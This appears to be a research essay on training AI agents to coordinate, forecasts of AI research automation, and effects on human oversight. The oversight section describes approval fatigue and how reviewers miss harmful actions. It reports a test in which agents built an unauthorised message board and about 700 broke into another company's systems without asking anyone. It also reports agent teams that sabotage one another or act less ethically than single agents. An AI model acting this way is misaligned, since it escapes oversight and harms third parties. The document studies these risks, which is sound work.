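1. The model attempts the task eight times. Its attempts differ because it picks each piece of text partly at random.
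2. A program tests each attempt and gives it 1 point if it passes and 0 if it fails.
3. The training software compares each score with the average. If two attempts pass, the average is 0.25, so each pass is 0.75 above it and each failure is 0.25 below.
4. The software adjusts the model to make the choices in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failed attempts less likely.
5. The process repeats with thousands of other tasks.

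If all eight attempts fail, each one's score equals the average and the model learns nothing, so the method needs tasks that the model sometimes solves. It also needs a cheap, fast and reliable way to check the results. Researchers call tasks that can be checked this way verifiable.

Progress has been fastest in programming and mathematics, which have many verifiable tasks. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had sped up on three measures, mostly in these two subjects. It cautions that the same may not be true of work with no automatic check.

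### Why management is hard to reward

Suppose a lead agent runs the shop's discount release. Tests can check the software within minutes, but the shop learns only months later whether customers used the discount codes and whether the accountant had to correct the tax. If each project takes three months and the agent has to see its result before starting the next, the agent gets four results a year to learn from, while a coding model can get thousands in a day.

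Each project also involves hundreds of decisions but yields only one outcome, which luck affects. If fuller briefs raised a project's chance of success from 50% to 55%, someone would need about 1,600 projects with fuller briefs and 1,600 without to have an 80% chance of telling the improvement from luck. Few companies run that many projects, and a company's projects differ in many ways besides their briefs.

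When several agents learn together, the training software also has to determine which of them deserve the reward, which researchers call the credit assignment problem. If the customer pays £81, every agent scores 0, including the database agent, which did its job properly. The web-page agent and the payment agent both subtracted the 10% discount, and either could have prevented the error by leaving the price alone. If training makes both of them less likely to subtract it, the next customer may pay the full £100.

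A developer could find out more by rerunning the project with only the payment agent's choice changed. The price would come out right, which shows that this choice mattered. But changing only the web-page agent's choice would also fix the price, so the reruns don't settle which agent should change. They also take a lot of compute, since testing 200 decisions with ten reruns each means running the project 2,000 times.

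Models could instead learn management by imitating good managers, as they learn much else from text. But *SearchSwarm* (Lan, Chen et al., 2026) notes that ordinary text rarely shows agents dividing up work and explaining it to each other. Published code seldom includes the instructions its programmers received or the plans that were rejected. Companies tend to keep meeting notes and staff messages private, and many decisions happen in conversations that nobody records.

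Simulated projects avoid some of these obstacles, because a developer can run thousands at once. But the quality of the reward then depends on how realistic the simulation is. For example, if a simulated client never loses patience, a lead agent can learn to miss deadlines.

### A prediction from August 2025

In Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025), Anson Ho and Jean-Stanislas Denain expected developers to make progress anyway, because they thought the benefits of working in parallel were too large to ignore. Anthropic's research system, in which a lead agent sends several other agents to search, had scored 90.2% higher than a single agent on the company's own test. It also used 3.75 times as many tokens, so some of the gain came from doing more work.

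That system relied on a long hand-written prompt, which set the subagents' roles and told the lead agent how many to start. Ho and Denain compared such prompts to "let's think step by step", a phrase people used to add to questions until better training made it unnecessary. They expected models to learn for themselves how many subagents to start, how to divide a task and how to handle conflicts. They wrote that they wouldn't be surprised if major announcements of models trained to coordinate came within a year or two.

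The Chinese company Moonshot made such an announcement about five months later, when it released its model Kimi K2.5. SearchSwarm followed in June 2026. Companies often keep their training methods secret, so other models may have had similar training.

Ho and Denain's prediction that hand-written roles would fade away has held up less well so far, although its two-year window runs until August 2027. In the second Fermat run, people still assigned one agent to lead and 999 to help. Even SearchSwarm learned to delegate from examples generated using detailed hand-written rules.

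Ho and Denain also accepted that teams bring large gains only when the parts of a task need little shared context, but they believed that most economically important tasks can be divided this way. The published training has concentrated on web research, which is unusually easy to divide, so it doesn't test that belief.

### Kimi's Agent Swarm

Moonshot trained K2.5 to act as a lead agent, which it calls an orchestrator. The lead decides how to split a task and creates up to 100 subagents to work on the parts at the same time. Reinforcement learning changes only the lead, while the subagents are fixed copies of an earlier version of the model.

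Keeping the subagents fixed while training the lead makes credit easier to assign. Prompting Guide, an online handbook, explains that a correct final answer doesn't mean every subagent performed well, so rewarding all of them would reinforce some bad work. With fixed subagents, the training software treats their reports like web search results, and the lead learns which requests produce useful reports. This also prevents two agents from correcting the same mistake at once.

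At first, the lead tends to do everything itself, because delegating badly earns less than working alone. Kimi calls this "serial collapse". To prevent it, the reward has three parts:

reward = λ₁ × (reward for starting subagents) + λ₂ × (share of their tasks finished) + (quality of the final result)

The first part encourages the lead to try delegating. Alone, it would also encourage the lead to start dozens of subagents with nothing useful to do, so the second part rewards the lead for assigning tasks that subagents can finish. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ shrink to zero during training, so by the end only the final result counts, and the lead has no reason to delegate unless that improves the result.

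The training also makes working alone impractical by limiting "critical steps", which are the lead's own steps plus those of the slowest subagent at each stage. Suppose the shop wants to know how France, Germany and Japan tax discounts. The lead takes 2 steps to assign the searches, which take 10, 12 and 30 steps, and then 3 steps to combine the answers. The total is 2 + 30 + 3 = 35 critical steps, while one agent would need 52 steps for the searches alone. Splitting the Japanese search into two halves of 15 steps would reduce the total to 20, but splitting the French search would save no steps. The lead therefore has to find the slowest part of a job, as a human project manager does.

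On searches that cover many items, a single agent needed 3 to 4.5 times as many critical steps as the swarm to reach the same performance, and the difference was larger at higher performance targets. In the company's internal tests, the swarm cut total running time by 80%.

These figures show that a trained team is faster than one agent, but not how much of the speedup came from training. An untrained lead with the same subagents might also have been much faster than one agent. Kimi's charts show accuracy and the amount of parallel work rising together during training, which suggests that the lead learned something. The agents in Avalon-M1, which trained on a collective reward, also changed how they organised themselves during training.

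Kimi's *Agent Swarm Capabilities* describes a newer version, K2.6, that uses the same training method with up to 300 subagents and 4,000 steps. A swarm that reached both limits would average about 13 steps per subagent, so most subagents would be doing short tasks. The lead agent itself takes only about 15 steps. The subagents don't learn during this training, so it doesn't teach them to question bad instructions or warn another agent.

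### SearchSwarm

Lan and colleagues instead trained a model to imitate successful examples. They first wrote rules for a lead agent that researches questions on the web. The lead must delegate long searches to subagents but decide for itself which idea to pursue. It must brief each subagent as it would a new colleague, explaining why the task matters, what the team already knows, what remains uncertain and which approaches have failed. Subagents must cite a source for every important conclusion so that the lead can check it.

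Models then worked through research questions under these rules. The researchers kept the lead's records only if they ended in a correct answer and had no faults such as invented sources. In some runs, they paired a strong lead with weaker subagents, because unreliable reports force a lead to check more carefully. They then trained a small model, Tongyi DeepResearch, to reproduce what the agents in these records had written and done.

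The main test was BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions whose short answers are hard to find on the web.

| Model | Use of subagents | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | None | 43.4% |
| Before training, with the rules and subagents available | Never called one | About 43% |
| After training, without subagents | None | 52.0% (200 questions) |
| After training, with subagents | Most of the lead's actions | 68.1% |

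The untrained model never called a subagent, even though its instructions encouraged it to, so Lan and colleagues did not score it separately. After training, more than 70% of the lead's actions on BrowseComp were calls to subagents. On another benchmark, GAIA, the lead opened web pages more than twice as often as it ran its own searches, often to follow up the sources in its subagents' reports. Many CooperBench agents neglected this kind of checking.

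The 24.7-point gain overstates what the model learned about delegation. About 8.5 points remain when the trained model works alone, so it also became better at research in general. The rest comes partly from extra context windows, which the untrained model didn't have. MiroThinker-1.7-mini, a model of the same size that manages its context differently, scored 67.9%, almost the same as SearchSwarm. Learning to delegate is therefore one good way to handle long searches, but this test doesn't show that it is better than the alternatives.

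The skill transferred to some new tasks. SearchSwarm was trained only on questions with short answers, but it averaged 64.2 on four tests of longer written answers, compared with 50.0 for the original model. However, its subagents are copies of itself, all working for one user, and Lan and colleagues describe the method as context management for a single agent rather than as a multi-agent system.

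### METR's November 2026 update

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has some evidence on how quickly models are improving at work with slow or unclear feedback, which neither experiment shows. It gives models a large set of tasks, rates each task by how long it takes a skilled person, and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, called the model's time horizon.

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that time horizons on METR's tasks, which are mostly software, are doubling about every 3.6 months. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. On coding and optimisation tasks, they usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested.

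The rate of growth is more certain than the 27-hour figure. Faisal (2026) notes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that most of the human times in the new set are estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* to allow for such uncertainty, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people's working times would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3, so the true value of a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere between 12 and 62 hours.

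METR also added tasks that require judgement. In one, models designed new evaluations for METR to use in its research, but staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. These tasks resemble part of the work of directing research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) covers the pace of research at Anthropic.

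Models are improving at these tasks too. METR rated the evaluations that models designed a year ago "clearly below the bar" and those designed by newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". A design can presumably pass that bar without being useful, since the staff found none of them useful. METR has only a few tasks of this kind, and its researcher Matt Putz expects trends on them to remain hard to establish.

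Press coverage of the update describes no task that tests management. Designing an evaluation comes closest, because it requires judging what colleagues will find valuable. But the model doesn't have to divide the job, brief anyone or take responsibility for another worker's mistakes. A 27-hour horizon means that a model can often finish alone what would take a person more than three working days, but it doesn't measure whether the model can explain that work to a colleague.

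Everyday assignments seem to be harder for models than test tasks. OpenAI reported in the same week that its models do worse on work its employees give them than on METR's original tasks. Faisal describes an analysis in which the author Ramez Naam used data from OpenAI and Google DeepMind to estimate horizons on such work at an 80% success rate. Naam's estimates were about 16 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. Extrapolating from METR's chart gave roughly 11 and 5 hours, or 41 and 33 times as long. Coordination could account for part of this difference, because employees' requests often depend on unwritten facts and other people's work. Vague instructions or poor tools could also contribute, and Naam's figures don't separate these causes.

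### Does coordination come with general ability?

Newer models often coordinate better than older ones, as newer Claude models did when they built a game together. This may simply follow from better general ability. A model that reasons well can work out that its partner lacks a fact, just as it can work out that a program lacks a variable. In Sun and colleagues' puzzle experiment, working in pairs reduced stronger models' performance less than weaker models'.

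SearchSwarm's rules also worked on a much larger model, DeepSeek V3.2, without training. It answered 47.7% of 200 BrowseComp questions correctly alone and 50.0% when it could call subagents but had little guidance. With the full rules, it delegated much more often and answered 57.7% correctly. The large model evidently had some ability to delegate but needed instructions to use it, while the small model did not follow similar instructions until it was trained.

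Other results suggest that models need specific training to coordinate. Kimi's lead agent tended to work alone until the reward favored working with other agents. In the study of shared memory, Claude Sonnet 5 rarely coordinated without prompting, while the smaller and older Haiku 4.5 always did. If unprompted coordination depended only on general ability, Sonnet 5 should have coordinated more often than Haiku 4.5, although the two models' effort settings also differed.

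The improvement between generations can't settle the question, because developers change many things at once. A new model may reason better and also have practised with subagents. The evidence so far is consistent with large models having much of the ability to coordinate but lacking the habit. Instructions can partly make up for this, as they did for DeepSeek and for Sun and colleagues' pairs, and training could make the habit permanent.

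A cleaner experiment would start with two identical copies of a model. Researchers would train one copy on tasks it does alone and the other on tasks it does in a team, with the same amount of computing power, and then test both copies alone and in teams. These invented scores show what the copy with only solo training might do:

| | One agent | Team | Coordination gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50 | 35 | 15 |
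| After solo training, if coordination follows from general ability | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| After solo training, if coordination needs its own training | 60 | 45 | 15 |

In the last case, the copy with team training should have a much smaller gap. If its gap also stayed at 15, neither kind of training would have helped, and researchers would have to look for another cause. The tasks must be hard enough that a single agent scores well below 100, since otherwise the team can catch up because the single agent has no room to improve. The final test should also use a different kind of teamwork from the training. For example, a model trained to divide web searches could be tested on CooperBench, where the parts overlap.

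Lan and colleagues came close to this design when they tested their trained model, SearchSwarm, with and without subagents. They would also need to test a copy trained on an equal number of successful single-agent searches. If that copy delegated well as soon as it had the rules and the subagents, general research skill would be enough for delegation. If it still never called a subagent, the examples of delegation must have taught SearchSwarm something that practice at searching does not.

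## How much would a coordination lag delay automation?

If AI systems coordinate less well than they code, people will have to manage projects for longer, and those projects will move at the pace of the people managing them. Forecasters have tried to estimate how long this delay would last. Data from AI research and programming show how much AI speeds up work while people still manage it, although coordination is only one of several things that could be limiting the speedup.

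### A forecast that put a number on coordination

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, describes AI systems that automate AI research within about two years. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) explains the reasoning behind the scenario's dates and estimates when an AI company would have a "superhuman coder". By definition, the company could use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many of these agents as it has research engineers, and each agent would finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the best engineer. The definition covers carrying out experiments but not deciding which ones are worth running.

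One of their two methods starts from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks with automatic scores. Lifland and Jurkovic estimated when AI would match the best people on these tasks given eight hours, then listed what such a system would still lack. They measured each item on the list, which they call a gap, in months of AI progress at the 2024 pace. A simulation drew a length for each gap from a range, added the lengths up, and then shortened the total because AI would increasingly speed up its own development. Forecasters from the company FutureSearch made their own estimates. The table shows the medians in months:

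| What the system still lacks | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finishing very long tasks | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Handling large codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working without outside feedback | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Handling parallel projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Low cost and high speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

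"Parallel projects" are separate projects that have to work together, such as one program that trains a model and another that analyses the results. This gap makes up about 3% of each column's total. The share is small because the forecasters thought a system that had already closed the gaps above it would have learned most of what it needed, not because they thought such work was easy. Lifland reasoned that a model able to do very long tasks across 100,000 lines of code would already have most of the skills.

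More of a manager's job falls under "working without outside feedback", where the system gets only a vague description of what to deliver and no tests. Lifland first guessed that agents would lose 1 to 18 months of progress if they could no longer make many attempts and keep the highest-scoring one. He multiplied this by 2 to 10, because real projects are much vaguer than the tasks behind that guess, and then took 10% to 50% of the result, because the system would already have learned to cope with poor feedback while reaching earlier milestones. Middling values, such as 4 months, a factor of 5 and 25%, give 5 months, close to his median of 6. His range runs from less than a month to almost four years.

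Jurkovic looked at METR's data, in which models reached a given success rate on messy tasks 7 to 15 months later than on tidy ones. FutureSearch's forecasters were the most pessimistic. They noted that agents on RE-Bench checked their scores 25 to 37 times an hour, while human experts checked about 3 times, so agents would lose more than humans would if the scores disappeared. They also expected agents to need memory to deal with dozens of people whose goals are unclear and keep changing, as project managers often do.

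Critics of the method argue that people are bad at guessing which abilities a job requires, so new gaps appear once AI has closed the listed ones. People once thought, for example, that a machine that could win at chess would be able to do almost anything. One defence is that RE-Bench is much closer to real work than chess is. The forecasters also allowed for surprises in the "anything else" row, but that row is only 13% of Lifland's total and 20% of FutureSearch's. If the unlisted gaps together took as long to close as the listed ones, Lifland's total would rise from about 43 months to 74.

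Teamwork between agents may be one of the gaps that the list of milestones leaves out. Every milestone describes what a system can build, and none requires agents to brief one another or decide whose work gets priority. Yet a company with 100 engineers would be running 3,000 superhuman coders, which could have about 4.5 million links between them. CooperBench showed that programming skill does not guarantee good teamwork.

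### How the forecast has changed

The forecasters first moved their dates later, then earlier. In May 2025, Lifland moved his median for a superhuman coder under this method from December 2028 to March 2030, mainly because he modelled diminishing returns to research better. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced the method that December and put full automation of coding three to five years later than the original model had. The following February, Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which they later revised to 75%.

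Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) report in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that by April coding agents had improved faster than they expected, and that Kokotajlo's median for full automation of coding had moved from late 2029 to the middle of 2028. In August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) switched to estimating that date from how much AI speeds up software engineers. They were no longer sure which time horizon would be enough to automate coding, or whether any finite one would be.

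The largest change came in November, when *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. A company with such an AI would rather dismiss all its human researchers than have the world's best human team without AI. Kokotajlo, who expects the fastest progress of the group, had previously given even odds of such an AI arriving before 2029. The update also put the chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028 between 35% and 65%.

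Their main reason was a report by METR, which implied that AI was already speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. That is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. In their own most aggressive model, the chance of such a large speed-up by November was less than 4%.

The new milestone, a company without human researchers, depends more on coordination than the old one, a superhuman coder. People can still choose the experiments and settle disputes when they work with a superhuman coder, but AI has to do both once there are no human researchers. The simpler methods in the November update extend overall trends, such as the share of research tasks that AI has automated or the speed-up that staff report. These trends include any delay that poor coordination already causes, but they would miss a delay that starts only when the last human managers leave, because until then those managers make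 up for what the agents can't do.

### How long a lag would last

Suppose coordination trails other skills by a factor of ten in time horizon. When agents can complete 27-hour tasks alone, they can manage only projects that would take a skilled person 2.7 hours. The delay is the time that coordination needs to grow tenfold:

delay = doubling time × log₂(10) = 3.6 months × 3.32 ≈ 12 months

The doubling time comes from Kinniment and colleagues. The calculation assumes that this pace continues, that coordination improves as fast as other capabilities, and that coordination has a time horizon, which nobody has measured. By the same formula, Lifland's 1.4 months for parallel projects would correspond to a lag of only about a factor of 1.3.

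The result changes a lot if coordination improves more slowly. The table shows the delay between when agents would complete a 216-hour task alone (more than five working weeks) and when they would manage a project of that length.

| Coordination now trails by | Delay if it doubles every 3.6 months | Delay if it doubles every 7.2 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 4 months | 18 months |
| 10 times | 12 months | 35 months |
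| 41 times | 19 months | 49 months |

The last row uses Naam's estimate of the shortfall for everyday work at OpenAI, and coordination probably accounts for only part of that shortfall. Coordination could plausibly improve more slowly, because management gives developers few quick results to train on. It could also improve faster for a while, because developers have only recently begun to train models to lead teams. If coordination started ten times behind and doubled every 1.8 months, the delay for a 216-hour project would be about two weeks.

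### How much faster projects would run in the meantime

During the delay, people would still coordinate while agents did the rest. Suppose a project takes a human team 100 days, and 20 of those days go on coordination that stays at human speed. Agents do the other 80 days' work 30 times as fast, the speed in the definition of a superhuman coder, and finish it in 2.7 days. The project now takes 22.7 days, so it runs 4.4 times as fast. For any share s that stays at human speed:

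speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/30)

If s is 5%, the project takes 8.2 days and runs 12 times as fast. Even infinitely fast agents could not make the project more than 5 times as fast in the first case or 20 times as fast in the second. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law.

The formula assumes that people and agents take turns. Letting them work at the same time would help very little, because the people alone need 20 days. The formula also assumes that the human work always takes 20 days, and this assumption matters more. If agents produced so much work that reviewing and combining it took 30 days instead, the speed-up would fall from 4.4 to 3.1. If the company settled more questions in advance and wrote better tests, the human work might shrink to 10 days, and the project would run almost 8 times as fast.

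The formula also describes one project at a time. A company can run more projects by hiring more managers, as long as the projects don't depend on one another.

A one-year lag in coordination would therefore delay only part of the benefit of automation by a year. In the 20% case, automation cuts the project from 100 days to 23 while people still coordinate it, and replacing them would save about 19 more. For a single product launch, the first saving matters far more. The remaining 19 days would matter more in AI research, because faster research produces better models, which speed up the next round of research.

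### Research at Anthropic

The best evidence on how much AI speeds up a real organisation comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks studying internal data and interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees. METR took no payment and did not test Anthropic's unreleased models itself.

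Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 times or 3 times would not have surprised them. Part of the evidence is a score that combines many benchmarks. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that this score had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including other companies' models gave 1.4.

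METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the current speed-up, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it. The blogger nostalgebraist offers another explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts that began in 2024. OpenAI's models also began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company started training them to reason at length. Agents were too weak then to have caused that change. Anthropic may have got the same boost from this kind of training a year later. If so, the doubling is weak evidence of how well AI helps with research. METR saw some evidence about the causes that it could not publish, so outsiders can't easily decide between the two explanations.

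In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work, but they make progress only twice as fast. There is a simpler explanation for this gap than coordination.

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) works backwards from the doubling of progress to the amount of research work it would require. (Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment.) Models improve through better algorithms and more training compute. If each contributes half of the progress and compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast for progress to double, because (3 + 1)/2 = 2. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally and the computing power for experiments doesn't change, tripling the pace of discovery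 takes nine (3²) times as much work from researchers.

Cotra's range is four to nine times, which she raises to about ten because faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner. This is close to the 12 times staff reported, so limited computing power and harder problems could explain the whole difference. But the equal weights are assumptions, and the published figures would be much the same if researchers also lost time to meetings and approvals.

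Cotra stresses that a tenfold speed-up is more like giving each researcher ten days of working time for every day that passes than like giving each one nine colleagues, since ten people don't get ten times as much done as one. Anthropic may therefore have gained so much partly because AI speeds up existing researchers without adding people for them to coordinate with.

METR's views on bottlenecks bear most directly on a coordination lag. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from speeding up further over the next year, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) adds that METR saw no strong diminishing returns either. But Anthropic, which had the right to remove any non-public information, removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including the details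 of bottlenecks. Anthropic said it did this because the details could help other developers speed up.

Readers therefore can't tell whether METR looked at coordination. Even if it did, the finding applies to an organisation where people still run the research. AI could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although staff described early signs that it soon might. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and now try far more ideas. Somebody still has to choose among those ideas and interpret the results. If this work gets harder as the number of experiments grows, the bottleneck may appear only later.

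### More code, but few more releases

Two studies of programmers show where extra output can be held up. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., July 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Pull requests per developer did double, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (September 2026) reports a less encouraging result from Demirer, Musolff and Yang: AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match.

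Under Amdahl's law, if coding ran 2.8 times as fast and releases came out only 1.3 times as fast, about 64% of the work behind a release must not have sped up. This estimate is probably too high, because the 2.8 comes from the largest increase in coding, 180%. The work that did not speed up would include design, testing and talking to customers as well as coordination.

Code review is the most likely way for coordination to delay releases. Suppose a developer spends 5 hours of a 40-hour week reading colleagues' code. If everyone writes twice as much and reviewers read at the same pace, the reading takes 10 hours. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in the second quarter of 2026 its typical engineer merged 8 times as much code per day as in 2024. Reading all of that at the old pace would take the whole 40 hours, so engineers must be reading less carefully, reading faster or letting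 AI do some of the reviewing.

But the extra code may also be worth less. Anthropic itself calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. A writer at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has argued that AI lets people produce a lot of very low-value code with little effort. A reader objected that this would require code to have become much worse, even though good companies hold developers responsible for the quality of what they submit. The steady share of reversed changes in He and colleagues' study supports this objection only weakly, because companies reverse changes that break something but seldom bother to reverse ones that are merely useless. Developers told to double their output can also split their work into smaller pull requests.

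Many companies also release software on a fixed schedule, so extra code makes each release bigger without making releases more frequent. Download figures suggest that customers did not want much more software, and better coordination inside a company would not change that.

Projects with a single developer could help separate these explanations, because that developer has no colleagues to wait for. If releases lagged behind code just as much in those projects, coordination between people could not be the main cause, but it probably would be if the lag appeared mostly in large teams. Without that comparison, coordination is a plausible cause of part of the difference, but the studies don't show how much. The studies also measured people using AI, so any coordination problem they reveal may not affect teams of AI agents.

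### Do organisations set the pace?

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026) that how quickly AI affects the world will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on AI's capabilities. They call AI transformative, expect it to keep improving quickly and take seriously the prospect that it will automate AI research. But they see a "growing chasm" between what it can do on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones.

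Suppose an agent can write the online shop's discount release in an hour. The accountant still has to approve the tax rule, the payment provider may need two weeks to certify the change, and the finance director wants to see last quarter's figures first. A better model would not shorten any of these steps. To release the discount sooner, the shop would have to change who approves what, and its staff may have good reasons to resist, since somebody will still be responsible if customers pay the wrong price.

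One reply is that new firms could avoid these delays by organising around AI from the start. They would have no old approval process to replace, and they could record every decision where agents can find it. Patel's automated firm is the extreme case. The first Fermat formalisation succeeded after people reorganised the work, which suggests how much the way work is organised can matter.

Yet a new firm still has to deal with older ones. Even Andon Labs' AI-managed café depended on permits, wholesalers and customers. A better firm also needs time to replace its rivals. One that starts with 1% of a market and doubles its share every year takes between five and six years to reach half. Competitors that fear losing their customers may reorganise sooner, but then they face the delays that Kapoor and colleagues describe.

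The time that organisational change adds therefore depends on the industry. AI companies need few outside approvals to run an experiment, can measure many of the results within days, and employ people who are eager to use the latest model. In a hospital or a bank, outside rules and slow results would probably delay automation for years even if agents coordinated perfectly. A lag in agents' coordination matters most in AI companies, because little else there would delay automation.

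## What would a coordination lag change for human oversight?

A delay in automating management would keep people close to the agents' work. To run the discount release, somebody at the shop has to divide the job, brief the agents, read their reports and combine the parts. She learns what the agents are doing as she does this, and she can stop them by refusing to take the next step. This supports a hopeful argument that while AI manages badly, companies need people in these positions, and those people will notice when something is wrong.

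A lag might also make it harder for agents to misbehave together. To do something their owners had forbidden, a group of agents would have to share information and stick to a plan, which agents often fail to do even on permitted tasks.

Managing a project also keeps people able to judge the work. A manager who put together the last ten releases, for example, knows what a normal one looks like. Tomašev and colleagues warn that people who step in only for emergencies and unusual cases lose the everyday experience they need to handle them, yet remain accountable for the result.

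### More agents than anyone can watch

The argument assumes that people can inspect what they handle. Suppose the shop's owner directs 300 agents and each asks for her approval five times a day. In an eight-hour day, she has about 19 seconds for each request, so she will probably approve most of them without reading them. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Anthropic and Perplexity both told a US government consultation that this "approval fatigue" is a core vulnerability.

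*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer as having a fixed amount of attention. In its example, one safety program requires a person's approval five times and another requires it hundreds of times. By the 300th routine request, the person is tired and used to clicking "approve", so a dangerous action gets through. Adding unnecessary requests therefore makes a reviewer less likely to catch the dangerous ones.

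Software can choose which requests the owner sees. Suppose 3 of the 1,500 actions are harmful and a careful review takes five minutes:

| What the owner sees | Requests a day | Time for each | Harmful actions among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 1,500 | 19 seconds | 3 |
| A random sample | 96 | 5 minutes | 0.2 on average |
| 90% of harmful actions and 5% of harmless ones | 78 | 6 minutes | 2.7 on average |
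| 90% of harmful actions and 20% of harmless ones | 302 | 1.6 minutes | 2.7 on average |

The filter in the third row solves most of the problem, but the one in the last row leaves her rushing again. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) recommends clear rules for when an agent must stop and ask, balancing the disruption of interrupting a person against the risk of an irreversible mistake.

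A filter that judges one action at a time would miss the £81 error, because each of the two subtractions is harmless alone. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) finds the same limitation in existing techniques for constraining agents, which all act on a single step or a single agent and guarantee nothing about the combined system.

Overload can also go unnoticed for a long time. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that "oversight saturation" can begin well before any specific failure gets through. Until a failure does get through, the shop's records would show that a person had approved every action. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) criticises governance frameworks for listing what overseers must be able to do without considering whether they realistically can.

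Companies may also hand over management before AI is good at it. *Fences, not Sandboxes* (Yegge, 2026) describes building a video game with 50 to 60 agents, 18 of which are long-lived "officers" that run the rest. Only five of the agents deal with people. A coordination lag keeps a human manager in place only if the AI manager's mistakes cost more than the human's time, which may not be true for a hobby project or a cheap product.

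Poor teamwork also doesn't reliably prevent agents from breaking rules together. Davenport (2026), in *It's the Agents, Stupid!*, describes an OpenAI test in which 1,200 agents were supposed to work separately. They set up a message board without permission and exchanged about 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents then broke into another company's systems. Fowler (2026), in *Fragments*, quotes the journalist Ezra Klein as observing that the agents never asked a human whether this was all right. Passing on a forbidden shortcut takes much less coordination than building a product, because each agent can use the shortcut alone.

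The incident is weaker evidence about monitoring because, as Anderson (2026) notes in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, OpenAI had deliberately switched off its monitoring systems for these tests. He adds that agents probably found the message board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat, so the group may have encouraged bad behaviour more than it created it.

### Firms that earn more and behave worse

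Poor coordination can itself cause harm. For example, agents with contradictory instructions sabotaged one another. It can also make a model less ethically restrained than it is when working alone. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 12 tasks to a single agent and to simulated firms whose agents ran on the same model.

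In ten of the tasks, a consultancy had to write a business plan. The researchers based these tasks on major enforcement actions by ten US agencies, so each client had a profitable but harmful option. In one, a bank wants to raise its lending profits by 25% and mentions that its most profitable customers include poor households that keep refinancing and paying late fees. The firm's managers, specialists and interns discussed the plan by email, while the single agent received a list of roles and had to simulate the discussion itself.

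The other two tasks were to write software. One program recommended news articles to maximize views, in a dataset where false stories tended to get more of them. The other decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, and treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one.

A model graded the business plans for commercial value and for ethics, using Anthropic's published principles for Claude as the ethical standard. For the software, the researchers measured views or costs, and the share of false stories or missed sepsis cases. The table shows the firm's average score minus the single agent's, on a scale from 0 to 1:

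| Task | Business, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business plans | +0.55 | −0.48 | +0.06 | −0.05 |
| News | +0.09 | −0.14 | +0.10 | −0.14 |
| Sepsis | +0.16 | −0.15 | +0.01 | −0.01 |

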